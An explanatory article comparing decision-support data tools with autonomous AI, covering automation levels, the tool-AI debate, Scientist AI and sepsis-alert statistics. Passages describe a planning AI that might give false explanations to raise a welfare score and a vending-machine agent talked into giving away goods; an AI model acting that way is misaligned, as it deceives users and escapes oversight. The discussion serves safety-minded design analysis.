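# Data tools that support human decisions compared with fully autonomous AI systems

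## How data tools and autonomous systems differ

A data tool gathers information, filters it and shows it to a person, who then decides what to do. An autonomous system acts on a case without a person approving that case first. Weather radar, a search engine and a program that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray are data tools. A thermostat, a spam filter and a driverless taxi are autonomous systems. Either kind can use artificial intelligence, and sometimes the same model serves both. For example, a program that estimates whether a card payment is fraudulent can show a warning to a bank clerk or block the payment itself. Engineers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued since the 1950s about how much of this work machines should do.

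### Six steps from sensing to acting

Most decisions involve roughly six steps: sensing the world, filtering the information, showing the result, weighing the options, choosing one, and acting on it. Take a driver who uses a map program on her phone to cross a city at rush hour. The program senses the traffic, largely from the positions and speeds of other people's phones, filters thousands of possible routes down to perhaps three, and shows them with an estimated time for each. The driver does the other three steps. She weighs the routes, and may know things the program has no data on, such as that her son gets carsick on winding roads. Then she chooses a route and drives it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used the same kind of program as his example when he argued for building AI as a tool.

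A map program can affect a driver's choice only through the information on its screen. A self-driving car chooses a path and follows it without having to show anything to a driver. Its sensors pick up the street, and its software separates pedestrians and lane markings from everything else in view. A planner then scores possible paths, picks one and sends commands to the steering and the brakes, many times a second. The car may have a screen to reassure its passenger, but the driving does not depend on it.

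The distinction between the two is not always clear. A map program drops thousands of routes before the driver sees any, and nobody approves those omissions. Whether a system acts without approval also depends on what counts as a case. A passenger who types an address into a self-driving car approves the trip but not the individual turns. The trip, which a person chose, is the sensible unit for studying where people travel, while studying crashes requires looking at the turns, which the car makes without approval.

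### Levels of automation

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device performing on its own a function that a person used to perform. Taken literally, this means that either a person or a machine performs each function. Designers long thought this way, according to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a study of people controlling a changing process together with a computer. Researchers later took up intermediate levels of automation to keep operators involved, so that they still know what is going on and perform better when they have to step in.

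The best-known scale of such levels comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. They wanted to know how the operator's job changes as the computer takes over more of it. Their scale has ten levels, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later restated. Applied to a car's route, it runs like this:

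| Level | What the computer does | The car at a motorway exit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing | The driver relies on memory |
| 2 | Lists all the options | A map displays every road |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen offers three routes |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen highlights the fastest |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The car takes the exit after the driver presses "yes" |
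| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The car takes the exit unless the driver cancels within ten seconds |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The car takes the exit and announces it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The car takes the exit and gives the reason if the driver asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own rules call for it | The car reports only detours of more than ten minutes |
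| 10 | Does everything, without regard to the person | The car has no display and no controls |

Autonomy, in the sense of acting on a case without prior approval, begins at level 6. At level 5, a car needs the driver's approval to change her route. At level 6, it changes the route unless she objects in time, so she can lose her route by looking out of the side window for ten seconds.

A single number for a whole system doesn't show which parts of the work are automated, though. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split the work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. The map program is near the top for acquiring and analysing, at about 3 or 4 for choosing, and at the bottom for carrying out. Old-fashioned cruise control has almost the opposite profile, because the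 driver watches the road and picks the speed while the machine works the throttle. It would be hard to say which of the two is more automated overall, and the answer would matter little.

The level of automation can vary between steps because the steps make different demands. A computer can easily read the speeds of a million phones, which no person could do, but whether saving ten minutes is worth taking a winding road depends on the passengers. A driver can notice and ignore an implausible estimate of travel time, but a wrong turn of the wheel at speed may leave no time for correction. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that designers set the level for each function by considering first how it affects the human operator's performance, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors are. They started from the observation that automation changes what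 people do rather than simply replacing part of their work.

Data tools and autonomous systems differ in degree, and the degree can vary from step to step. More automation therefore need not mean less human control. A driver who replaces radio traffic reports with live data from phones automates much more of her sensing, and she has more routes to choose from. Her control shrinks when automation extends to deciding and acting.

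### Automating and informating

Levels of automation describe how work is divided between people and machines, but not what people can learn from a machine's work. Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) covers that subject, drawing on years of studying factories and offices as they adopted computers. Zuboff observed that older machines act only on the product, while computerised ones also record what they are doing. A supermarket checkout scanner, for example, speeds up the queue and also creates a record that shows stockroom staff a can of soup has gone. Zuboff uses "automate" to mean having a machine perform a task, and coined "informate" to mean turning the task into information that people can see, share and think about.

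Informating changed what workers needed to know. In Zuboff's account, craft workers had stood next to the material and judged it by touch, sight and smell, and few could have put what they knew into words. In one mill's control room, she found workers sitting in front of screens full of numbers. To read those numbers, they needed what she called intellective skills, the ability to think abstractly and reason explicitly about a process they no longer touched.

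She thought intelligence might be concentrated in the machine, leaving workers dependent, docile and privately cynical, or managers might train people to use the new information and exercise judgement over the machines. The workplaces she studied showed some of each. *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, reported that many office workers found computers made their jobs more mechanical and complained of feeling chained to their desks, while others got more interesting work and a better understanding of what their company was doing.

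Zuboff argued that one machine both automates and informates, so the two terms do not separate autonomous systems from data tools. A driverless taxi takes every turn without approval, but it can also log its near misses, and a city engineer may learn from the log that a junction needs a traffic light. The taxi takes over one decision from people while giving them better information for another. Such records can also be about people. Zuboff compared the computerised workplace to a panopticon, a prison built so that a guard can see into every cell, because managers could now watch work that they had never been able to see.

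In *In the Age of the Smart Artificial Intelligence*, Jarrahi applied the distinction to machine learning and found a problem that Zuboff's machines did not pose in the same form. A neural network (software that learns its own rules from examples) may provide no explanation of how it reached a recommendation, so its log records what it did but not why. Automating a task then still produces data about it, but people may learn much less from that data than Zuboff hoped.

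### Where the idea of augmentation came from

The idea of using machines to strengthen human thinking is about as old as artificial intelligence. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, W. Ross Ashby (1956), a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), drew a comparison with muscle power. James Watt's steam engine let a small effort control a large one, a greater advance than breeding stronger slaves, as the Romans might have tried. Intelligence tests had found nobody with an IQ above 200, so Ashby wanted a machine that would amplify intellect in a similar way.

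Ashby treated solving a problem as selecting the right answer from many possible ones. He measured selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. If he knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to ring Green, he has made a one-bit selection. His secretary then looks up Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. Ashby's choice has led to a much larger selection by someone else, and a machine could do the secretary's part.

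On a larger scale, people would list the conditions they want from society, such as Ashby's examples of fewer than 100,000 unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week. A machine coupled to the economy would then keep changing things until those conditions held. Today we would call this an extreme kind of autonomous system, because its designer sets the target but approves none of the steps towards it. "Intelligence amplification" later became a name for the alternative to autonomous machines, but it originally meant something closer to them.

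In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) wanted computers to take over the routine work of gathering, filtering and showing data while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results, at least until machines outdid the brain at most things. In 1957 he had tracked his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by searching for data, converting it and plotting graphs. He once needed several hours of calculation to make six sets of measurements comparable, and then a few seconds to see what they meant. Licklider acknowledged that this was a sample of one, but it suggested that the bottleneck was preparing the data.

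Licklider also described "humanly extended machines", an arrangement he did not want. Engineers had meant to automate these systems completely, and human operators mostly did whatever had proved infeasible to automate. The safety driver in an experimental self-driving car, who waits in case the software fails, has a similar role. A system can therefore include a person without being designed to help that person think.

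Douglas Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) described a research program at the Stanford Research Institute that aimed to increase a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. Engelbart gives the example of an architect working at a large screen. The architect enters walls and windows. The computer, which Engelbart calls the "clerk", calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

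Engelbart counted computers as only one of the things that extend a person's abilities, along with other physical artifacts, language, methods of working, and training. He treated the trained person and all these aids as a single system to be improved. On this view, a laboratory test of the computer alone shows little about its worth as a tool, and one has to measure the person using it.

### Augmentation and complementarity

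Such a measurement needs three numbers: how well the person does alone (H), how well the AI does alone (A), and how well the person does with the AI (T). Augmentation means that the person does better with the AI than without it (T > H). Complementarity, which many papers call synergy, means that the person with the AI does better than either does alone (T > max(H, A)). If, on some set of cases, the person is right 70% of the time, the AI 80%, and the person with the AI 76%, the result is augmentation but not complementarity.

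Over 1,000 cases, the person alone makes 300 mistakes, the person with the AI makes 240, and the AI alone makes 200. The tool therefore prevents 60 mistakes, but leaving the decision with the person results in 40 more than letting the AI decide. The same experiment can be cited to support either the tool or full automation.

Which comparison matters depends on the available options. If the law requires a doctor's signature on every diagnosis, a hospital can't use the AI alone, so it should care about the rise from 70% to 76%. If a company is free to run the AI by itself, it has to compare 76% with 80%, and the case for keeping a person involved must rest on something other than average accuracy.

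When the AI is less accurate than the person, the tests for augmentation and complementarity give the same result, because the pair only has to beat the person's own score. If the person scores 70% alone, the AI 60% and the pair 72%, the pair passes both tests. The tests can give different results when the AI is more accurate than the person. If the AI scored 95% and the pair 90%, the person would do far better than before, but the pair would still make twice as many mistakes as the AI alone.

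## Reasons to build tools that inform a person who decides

Besides accuracy, the arguments for data tools concern who sets the goals, what people know that machines don't, whether anyone catches errors in time, who is responsible for the result, and how a good tool helps its user think. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

### The person supplies the goals

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known version of this argument in May 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of future AI. The institute feared that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would pursue a badly specified goal very competently, and it wanted to learn how to build one with reliably good goals. Karnofsky replied in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) that an AGI might not need goals of its own.

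In his account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a set of data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool displays A with its likely consequences and some other actions that score well. With a map program, the driver sets P when she asks for the fastest route. She can still reject a winding route because her son gets carsick, which P leaves out. The omission only means that she sees a bad suggestion, whereas a self-driving car with the same P would take the winding route.

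Karnofsky thought programmers could separate choosing an action from carrying it out in nearly all software. Anyone able to build an agent could therefore build a tool by having the software display its choice instead of executing it. IBM's Watson, for example, answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also list its top answers with their scores. Karnofsky expected AGI to work this way by default. If a tool needed more data, it could propose a way to collect it, and people could stop reviewing these proposals once the process had proved safe. Some objected that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that such people would ignore safety theory too, so the remedy was security against them.

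Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered a month later in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), where he argued that removing the last step leaves most of the difficulty in place. No planner can examine every possible plan. Even a map program would use shortcuts that find a good route without guaranteeing the best one, so the route it displays depends on the search method as well as on P.

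The display step is also harder than it sounds. A program that explains a plan needs some criterion for selecting what to tell the user. If the criterion is the user's welfare as the program measures it, a false explanation may score higher than a true one. Selecting for accuracy can also go wrong. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program replies, with 99.999% reliability, that he will soon die of it. He kills himself in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost. Yudkowsky argued that the explanation can bring back the goals Karnofsky hoped to leave out, though he didn't claim that any particular failure was certain.

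### Plans that nobody can check

A person's approval protects her only if she can tell a good plan from a bad one. In Yudkowsky's example, Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, recommends a pawn move and the player asks why. The full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Or suppose an AI proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Nobody can work out by hand whether the protein will even fold into the predicted shape. The user has to take such answers on faith, and after a dozen of them her approval is a formality.

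This is a serious objection, but it is stronger for some tasks than others, because people can often check a result without understanding how the machine reached it. A driver can't reconstruct how the software chose her route, but she knows within the hour whether it was quick. A laboratory can make the protein and test it on cells before any patient takes it. The chess player can't try the pawn move without committing to it, and a military plan or tax reform is closer to that case. Human approval therefore protects people best where trials are easy to run and results come quickly.

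Yudkowsky also denied that most software works like a map program. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human approval. People notice the programs that show them things and overlook the rest. In most cases, he thought, getting human advice takes too much time or effort, or adds too little. Gwern developed this point in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that tools tend to become agents.

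By 2016 Karnofsky had given up part of his position. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, he gave two reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding the results of its actions, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool, and deep learning made it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its answers. He had known of both possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely. He still saw some potential in tools, but he now saw a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible.

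Karnofsky's proposal still has two benefits. A system that can't execute its plans has one less way to do harm, and a person can reject a plan for reasons that nobody wrote into P, the parameter the system maximizes. But his claim that building any agent also yields a transparent tool with almost no extra work has not held up. Yudkowsky's points about explaining and checking plans still hold, although they apply most strongly to systems far more capable than a map program. He left open whether a planning tool might turn out to be the best design.

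### What people know that no sensor records

The argument from human knowledge applies to ordinary software. Palantir, whose data-analysis software intelligence analysts use, made it in an essay on the site about:intel. An analyst may receive phone records, emails, bank data and informants' reports, in different formats and far more than she can read. The software represents this data as people, objects and events and draws the links between them, so she can look for the right questions to ask. Palantir argues that she should remain in charge because her adversaries are working to evade detection. Something may happen that the model has no variable for. The program cannot detect that a variable is missing, but an experienced analyst may sense that something is off.

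Palantir sells the product it argues for in this essay, and it offers no measurements. An analyst's sense that something is off can also be wrong, and Palantir acknowledges that analysts misread data and make poor decisions.

In *Design Sketches: Angels-on-the-Shoulder* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a tool for preparing decisions and notes that the information relevant to real decisions is often hard to put into words. For example, a manager choosing whom to send to an angry client may know that one employee stays calm when people shout, but this may not be recorded anywhere.

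The advantage can shrink, though, as the system learns more of what the person knows. Forethought's tool would interview its user and read her email before writing a brief, and Forethought expects commercial pressure to make AI systems better at taking in such context. The argument is strong for decisions about particular people and places, where much knowledge is never written down, but weaker for a suspicious card payment, where the bank's records may hold nearly everything the clerk would look at.

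### A check before anything happens

A data tool's error has no effect until a person acts on it, so that person has a chance to catch the error first. Argamon (2026) makes this case in *Autonomous or Assistive Intelligence?* with an experiment in which The Wall Street Journal let an AI agent run an office vending machine. The agent bought a live fish, let people talk it into discounts, and gave away a PlayStation 5. A manager who had to approve each transaction would presumably have refused to give away the PlayStation.

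Argamon adds that people find it less embarrassing to haggle with a bot than with a person, so they push harder than they would with a human shopkeeper. He wants designers to plan the whole system, with the AI drafting, checking and flagging problems, people approving and handling exceptions, and deliberate delays where money or safety is at stake.

Whether human approval reduces errors depends on the agent as well as the person. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 orders, of which 50 are bad, and a manager reviews them. She stops 30 of the bad orders and mistakenly refuses 19 of the 950 good ones. That leaves 20 bad orders and 19 refused good ones, or 39 errors instead of 50. Now suppose a better agent makes only 10 bad proposals in 1,000. If the manager makes mistakes at the same rates, she stops 6 of the bad orders and refuses about 20 good ones, so there are about 24 errors, compared with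 10 without her review.

Counting errors equally may be the wrong measure. A refused order for crisps costs almost nothing, while a free games console costs hundreds of dollars, so the manager's check may still be worthwhile. The case for a check is strongest where a mistake is hard to undo and a refusal does little harm, but it is weak where delay causes the damage, as with a car's emergency braking. The example also assumes that the manager reads the thousandth order as carefully as the first, but people often fail to catch bad machine advice.

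### Someone to hold responsible

Argamon also wants people to own the decisions and remain accountable for them. A person who decides can explain her reasons afterwards, and others can correct or punish her. Palantir describes software that supports this accountability by logging what each analyst does. A separate feature lets compliance staff with no programming experience search the log, for example to see whether someone exported data improperly.

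However, accountability doesn't strictly require a person to make each decision. The company that runs a driverless taxi can pay for a crash even though nobody approved the turn that caused it, and a log can record a machine's actions as well as an analyst's. A person's signature doesn't guarantee much either. A clerk who signs 400 machine-written refusals in an eight-hour day has a little over a minute for each. If she is blamed for a bad one, whoever set that pace may escape responsibility.

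The argument is strongest where someone with the authority to decide otherwise owes people a reason for the decision, as a judge owes a defendant. In other cases, it supports clear rules about who is accountable for a system, and an autonomous system can have those too.

### Tools that change how people think

The tools described so far supply answers or suggestions. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen (2017) think the most valuable thing tools do is transform thought. This happens when people absorb a new way of representing things and then think with it, whereas they outsource thought when a computer solves a problem and returns the answer. Descartes provided such a representation in 1637 when he showed how to express geometry as algebra. Carter and Nielsen trace the idea that computers could transform thought to Engelbart, and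 they wanted to see whether machine learning could produce more tools that do so.

One example is a tool for designing fonts. An image of one letter, 64 pixels by 64, contains 4,096 numbers, but a neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts learned to draw a letter from only 40. The user drags some bold fonts into one box and some ordinary ones into another. The program averages the 40 numbers for each group and subtracts the ordinary average from the bold one. The result, *b*, is a direction that roughly means "bolder". To embolden a new letter whose numbers are *z*, the program draws *z* + α*b*, and the user sets the amount of change by adjusting α.

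The results reflect more knowledge of letter design than most users have. When a user makes a capital A bolder, the network moves the crossbar down, as professional designers do, although nobody programmed that rule. If the lines were only thickened, the enclosed space at the top would soon fill in. Users can also make their own directions, such as more or less serif, by choosing five to ten examples of each. Carter and Nielsen hope that people who use the tool will start to think about letters in terms of these operations, as practised Photoshop users think in layers.

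They acknowledge its faults. Strong bolding roughens the edges, and many of the generated fonts lack the tail on the Q. In some models of faces, moving in the "smile" direction also makes a face look more feminine, because more of the women than the men in the training photographs were smiling. The rule about the enclosed space also stays hidden in the network, so a user can benefit from it without learning it.

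Carter and Nielsen demonstrate their tool without measuring whether its users think better. They admit that this is subjective and difficult to measure, and propose wide adoption by creators as a long-term test of such tools. Of the arguments for data tools, the claim that they improve users' thinking is therefore the least tested, but it is also the least weakened by better AI. Carter and Nielsen point out that people still get something from learning to play chess well, even though machines play it better.

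### Forethought's design sketches

The most detailed recent plans for data tools come from Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a series by Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. They worry that AI is advancing faster than people can understand it, and want to use AI to help people reason and coordinate. They call the designs early sketches and expect that in some cases the most sensible tools will look quite different. Forethought's *Design Sketches: Collective Epistemics* (2025) covers tools for judging what to trust, and its *Design sketches: tools for strategic awareness* (2026) covers tools for understanding what is happening and what may come next. The sketches of personal decision support include the briefing tool and "guardian angels", which would warn people before they do something they could regret.

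| Tool | What the person would get | What existed when Forethought wrote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Community notes for everything | Context beside a misleading claim, on any website | Bots writing notes on X, which human raters must approve |
| Reliability tracking | A speaker's past record on a topic | Early prototypes |
| Ambient superforecasting | A probability in answer to a plain question about the future | AI systems that forecast about as well as strong human forecasters |
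| Scenario planning on tap | A summary of hundreds of simulated futures | Language models able to support a basic version |
| Deep briefing | The main options and trade-offs for one decision | Chatbots that help with parts of the job |

A reliability tracker would be one such tool. Suppose a reader opens an article in which a mayor promises a new tram line by 2030. The tool collects the mayor's past public statements, extracts specific, dated claims, and sorts them into facts, predictions and promises. A language model then scores the claims by comparing the facts with primary sources, the predictions with later events, and the promises with what the mayor delivered and when. The tool combines these scores into a rating for each type of claim. The reader might see that the mayor kept three of eleven transport promises on time, and she could open each judgement to see the reasoning. She then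 decides how much to trust the new promise.

Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, depending on how many claims the tool examines and how thoroughly. The upper end is expensive for one reader but not for a rating that thousands share. The social problems look harder to solve. For disputed subjects, Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources to trust, which could leave each political camp with its own ratings. Politicians could avoid a bad score by promising nothing specific or by deleting old statements, so the tool would have to track that too. People with poor ratings would have reason to attack the tool, build a rival or sue.

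The tools for strategic awareness have a different weakness. Forethought warns that the same forecasts could help people scheme against everyone else, and that if more computing power produces better forecasts, the rich would have the best ones. It guesses that the tools would do more good than harm, especially if many people had them, but says this judgement is worth revisiting. The tools are also difficult to check, because nobody can tell until 2030 whether a simulation of that year was informative, and people may be persuaded by a coherent story long before then.

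### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has returned to the idea of powerful AI with no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. Its world model would generate theories that explain the available data, and a second part would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Karnofsky's tool searches for the action that maximises P, while Scientist AI would estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given other statements. The paper argues that such estimates are enough to help scientists form hypotheses and design experiments.

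Two features of the design address Yudkowsky's worry about how a program selects what to tell people. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes both in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). First, the system learns to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so it can explain what people write without adopting their aims or errors. Second, training never rewards the system for the consequences of its answers, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance. An answer that pleases or frightens the user then gets no more reward than an equally accurate one that doesn't. Because a prediction can still change the outcome, as an election forecast might, Bengio and colleagues would also ask the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence.

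In July 2026 LawZero released a formal safety case for the predictor. LawZero argues that serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers, and that training doesn't encourage this and penalises the inaccurate probabilities it would involve. It concludes that, under the stated conditions, the chance of training a dangerous predictor is extremely small. LawZero acknowledges that this result rests on assumptions and has proposed experiments to test them. The argument doesn't cover honest one-off mistakes, deliberate misuse, or larger systems that act on the predictor's answers. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons".

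Scientist AI remains a proposal under development. In mid-July 2026, LawZero's leaders still hoped to create a safe model, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). If it works, it would ease the problem of plans that nobody can check, at least for questions that come up often. A user who can't follow the reasoning could still check whether statements the system rates 90% likely turn out true about nine times in ten. For a decision that nobody has faced before, she would have to assume that the system's probabilities are just as reliable.

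Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for autonomous agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit people had set. In that role, Scientist AI would be part of an autonomous system, because nobody would review each action before the software allowed or blocked it.

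## How a tool chooses what a person sees

A data tool has to leave out most of the information it gathers because people can use very little of it. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that the human senses take in about a billion bits per second, while human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. By selecting what to show, the tool also determines which facts the person never gets to consider.

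### A billion bits in, about ten out

Zheng and Meister calculate the figure of 10 bits per second by counting how many meaningfully different things a person could do in a given time. For example, an advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so she works at about 10 bits per second. How hard she strikes the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

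People memorize at a similar rate, so slow fingers don't explain the figure of 10 bits per second. In 2023 Tommy Cherry studied a scrambled Rubik's Cube for about 5.5 seconds, then solved it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at roughly 12 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. The rates for speech (39 bits per second) and reading (28 to 45) are higher, so 10 is a rough order of magnitude.

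The figure of a billion bits per second comes from the eye. A cone, a cell that responds to coloured light, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in each eye have a combined capacity of about 1.6 billion. However, neighbouring cones often receive nearly the same light, and the retina compresses the signal at least tenfold before it leaves the eye. The optic nerve still carries information about ten million times faster than a typist uses it.

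Critics mainly dispute what the figure of 10 bits per second covers. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that he and a colleague, Pruszynski, also published this objection. An older study, *Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More* (2011), supports them. It compared repeated performances of the same whole-body movements and found between 640 and 1,653 bits per second.

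The two sides are largely counting different things. The dance study counts fine details of body movement, while Zheng and Meister count only differences that change the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, points out that existing estimates come from natural bodies and fixed interfaces, and that much of the complexity of behaviour may lie in the body and in lower-level nerve control. For data tools, it is enough that the limit holds for conscious tasks, because reading a screen and deciding what to do are deliberate. Sauerbrei himself called the argument for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that the limit is "roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation".

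A new channel, such as a vibrating belt, can free a person's eyes, but somebody still has to choose what to send through it, and the right choice keeps changing. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister gives the example of a driver whose eyes dart between the mirrors and the speedometer, each of which requires a different 10 bits. The driver makes these switches herself, whereas the designer of a data tool has to decide most of them in advance.

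### From measurements to an alert

Hospital alerts for sepsis are a well-studied case. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill. Early antibiotics and fluids improve a patient's chances, but the first signs look like those of many other illnesses. The Epic Sepsis Model, a program from the electronic medical records company Epic Systems, checks patients' records for those signs. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using the program's second version by August 2025.

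The filter starts with raw measurements, such as blood pressure and laboratory results. Epic's developers considered 900 variables and built the model on 66 features. The model combines these into a score from 0 to 100 by adding up the results of many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no tests. A higher score means more risk, though a score of 40 doesn't mean a 40% chance of sepsis. The hospital sets a threshold, for example 25, and an alert appears on a clinician's screen when a patient's score reaches it.

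The model recalculates every score every 15 minutes, so a ward of 30 patients produces 2,880 scores a day. Few nurses would want to read them all. But a nurse who sees only alerts can't tell a score of 24 from a 3, or a 26 from a 90, because the threshold reduces each score to a yes or a no. Much of the tool's usefulness therefore depends on where the hospital sets the threshold.

### Misses and false alarms

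At a given threshold, a tool's sensitivity is the share of ill patients for whom it raises an alert, and its specificity is the share of patients without the illness for whom it does not. If 20 of 1,000 patients are ill, a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity raises an alert for 16 of the 20 and misses 4. It also wrongly raises an alert for 98 of the other 980 patients, or 10%. Of the 114 alerts in total, 16 are correct, or 14%.

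This last figure is the positive predictive value. If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the prevalence (the share of patients who are ill), it equals

*s·p* / [*s·p* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)].

In the example, that is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098). The tool is right about most patients, yet most of its alerts are wrong, because there are 49 patients without the illness for every one who has it. The figure changes a great deal with the prevalence and with the threshold:

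| Per 1,000 patients | Ill | True alerts | Missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tool above | 20 | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| Same tool, rarer illness | 5 | 4 | 1 | about 100 | 4% |
| Same tool, commoner illness | 100 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 47% |
| Lower threshold (sensitivity 95%, specificity 70%) | 20 | 19 | 1 | 294 | 6% |
| Higher threshold (sensitivity 60%, specificity 97%) | 20 | 12 | 8 | 29 | 29% |

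Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Only a better score or better data can reduce both. Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A tool with a low predictive value can still be useful. At 14%, a nurse makes about seven checks to find one ill patient. If each check takes five minutes, she spends 35 minutes per case. That is worthwhile if the patient gets antibiotics hours sooner, but wasted if the nurse would have noticed the illness anyway.

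Researchers often summarise a score with the AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without the illness. A score no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Because each comparison involves one patient of each kind, the AUC does not reflect how rare the illness is.

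A model with a high AUC can therefore still produce mostly false alerts, as Singla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) warn in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a review of eight models. One of these, Sepsis Watch, had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.96 in four emergency departments, but only 18 to 25% of its alerts would have been right, averaged over different levels of sensitivity.

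### What two validations of the Epic model found

Choosing what to count matters as much as choosing the threshold. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The model ran silently, so its alerts couldn't influence staff. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the stays.

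Tuttle and colleagues counted each stay once and found an AUC of 0.86. At a threshold of 25, the sensitivity was 62% and the specificity 87.6%. The model flagged 650 stays in which sepsis developed, typically about two hours before onset, and roughly 3,800 in which it didn't. The positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

They then checked the model hour by hour, comparing the highest score from the previous two hours with whether sepsis began within the next eight. The AUC fell to 0.62 and the predictive value to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

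Suppose a patient's score passes 25 on Monday, falls back, and rises again on Thursday shortly before sepsis begins. The count by stay uses only the eight hours before onset, so it records a success and leaves out Monday's alert, although a nurse who responded to that alert would have found no sepsis. The count by stay also favours the model because patients without sepsis had less time to set off a false alert. They stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis.

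The hourly count is closer to what staff would experience, but it can overcount false alerts. One brief spike can count as a false alert in two successive hours, and an alert ten hours before the onset counts as false even though it might have helped. The 24 to 1 ratio therefore measures how often a high score was wrong, and a hospital using the alerts could see a different number of interruptions.

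Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that, unlike the Boston hospitals, had tuned the model to their own patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 when each visit counted once. For individual predictions with a 12-hour horizon, it ranged from 0.75 to 0.85, well above the Boston figure. Even so, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

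The threshold needed to catch 60% of the cases Wong and colleagues analysed also differed from place to place. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases if it had used Emory's setting.

A single threshold can also fail within one hospital. In the Boston data, 7.0% of patients over 69 had sepsis, compared with 0.7% of those under 34. The tool's predictive value was lower in the older group (13.7% against 22.9%), although by the formula above it would have been far higher if sensitivity and specificity were the same in both groups. At the threshold of 25, the tool wrongly flagged nearly a third of the older patients without sepsis but fewer than 1% of the younger ones, probably because older people have more abnormal readings for other reasons.

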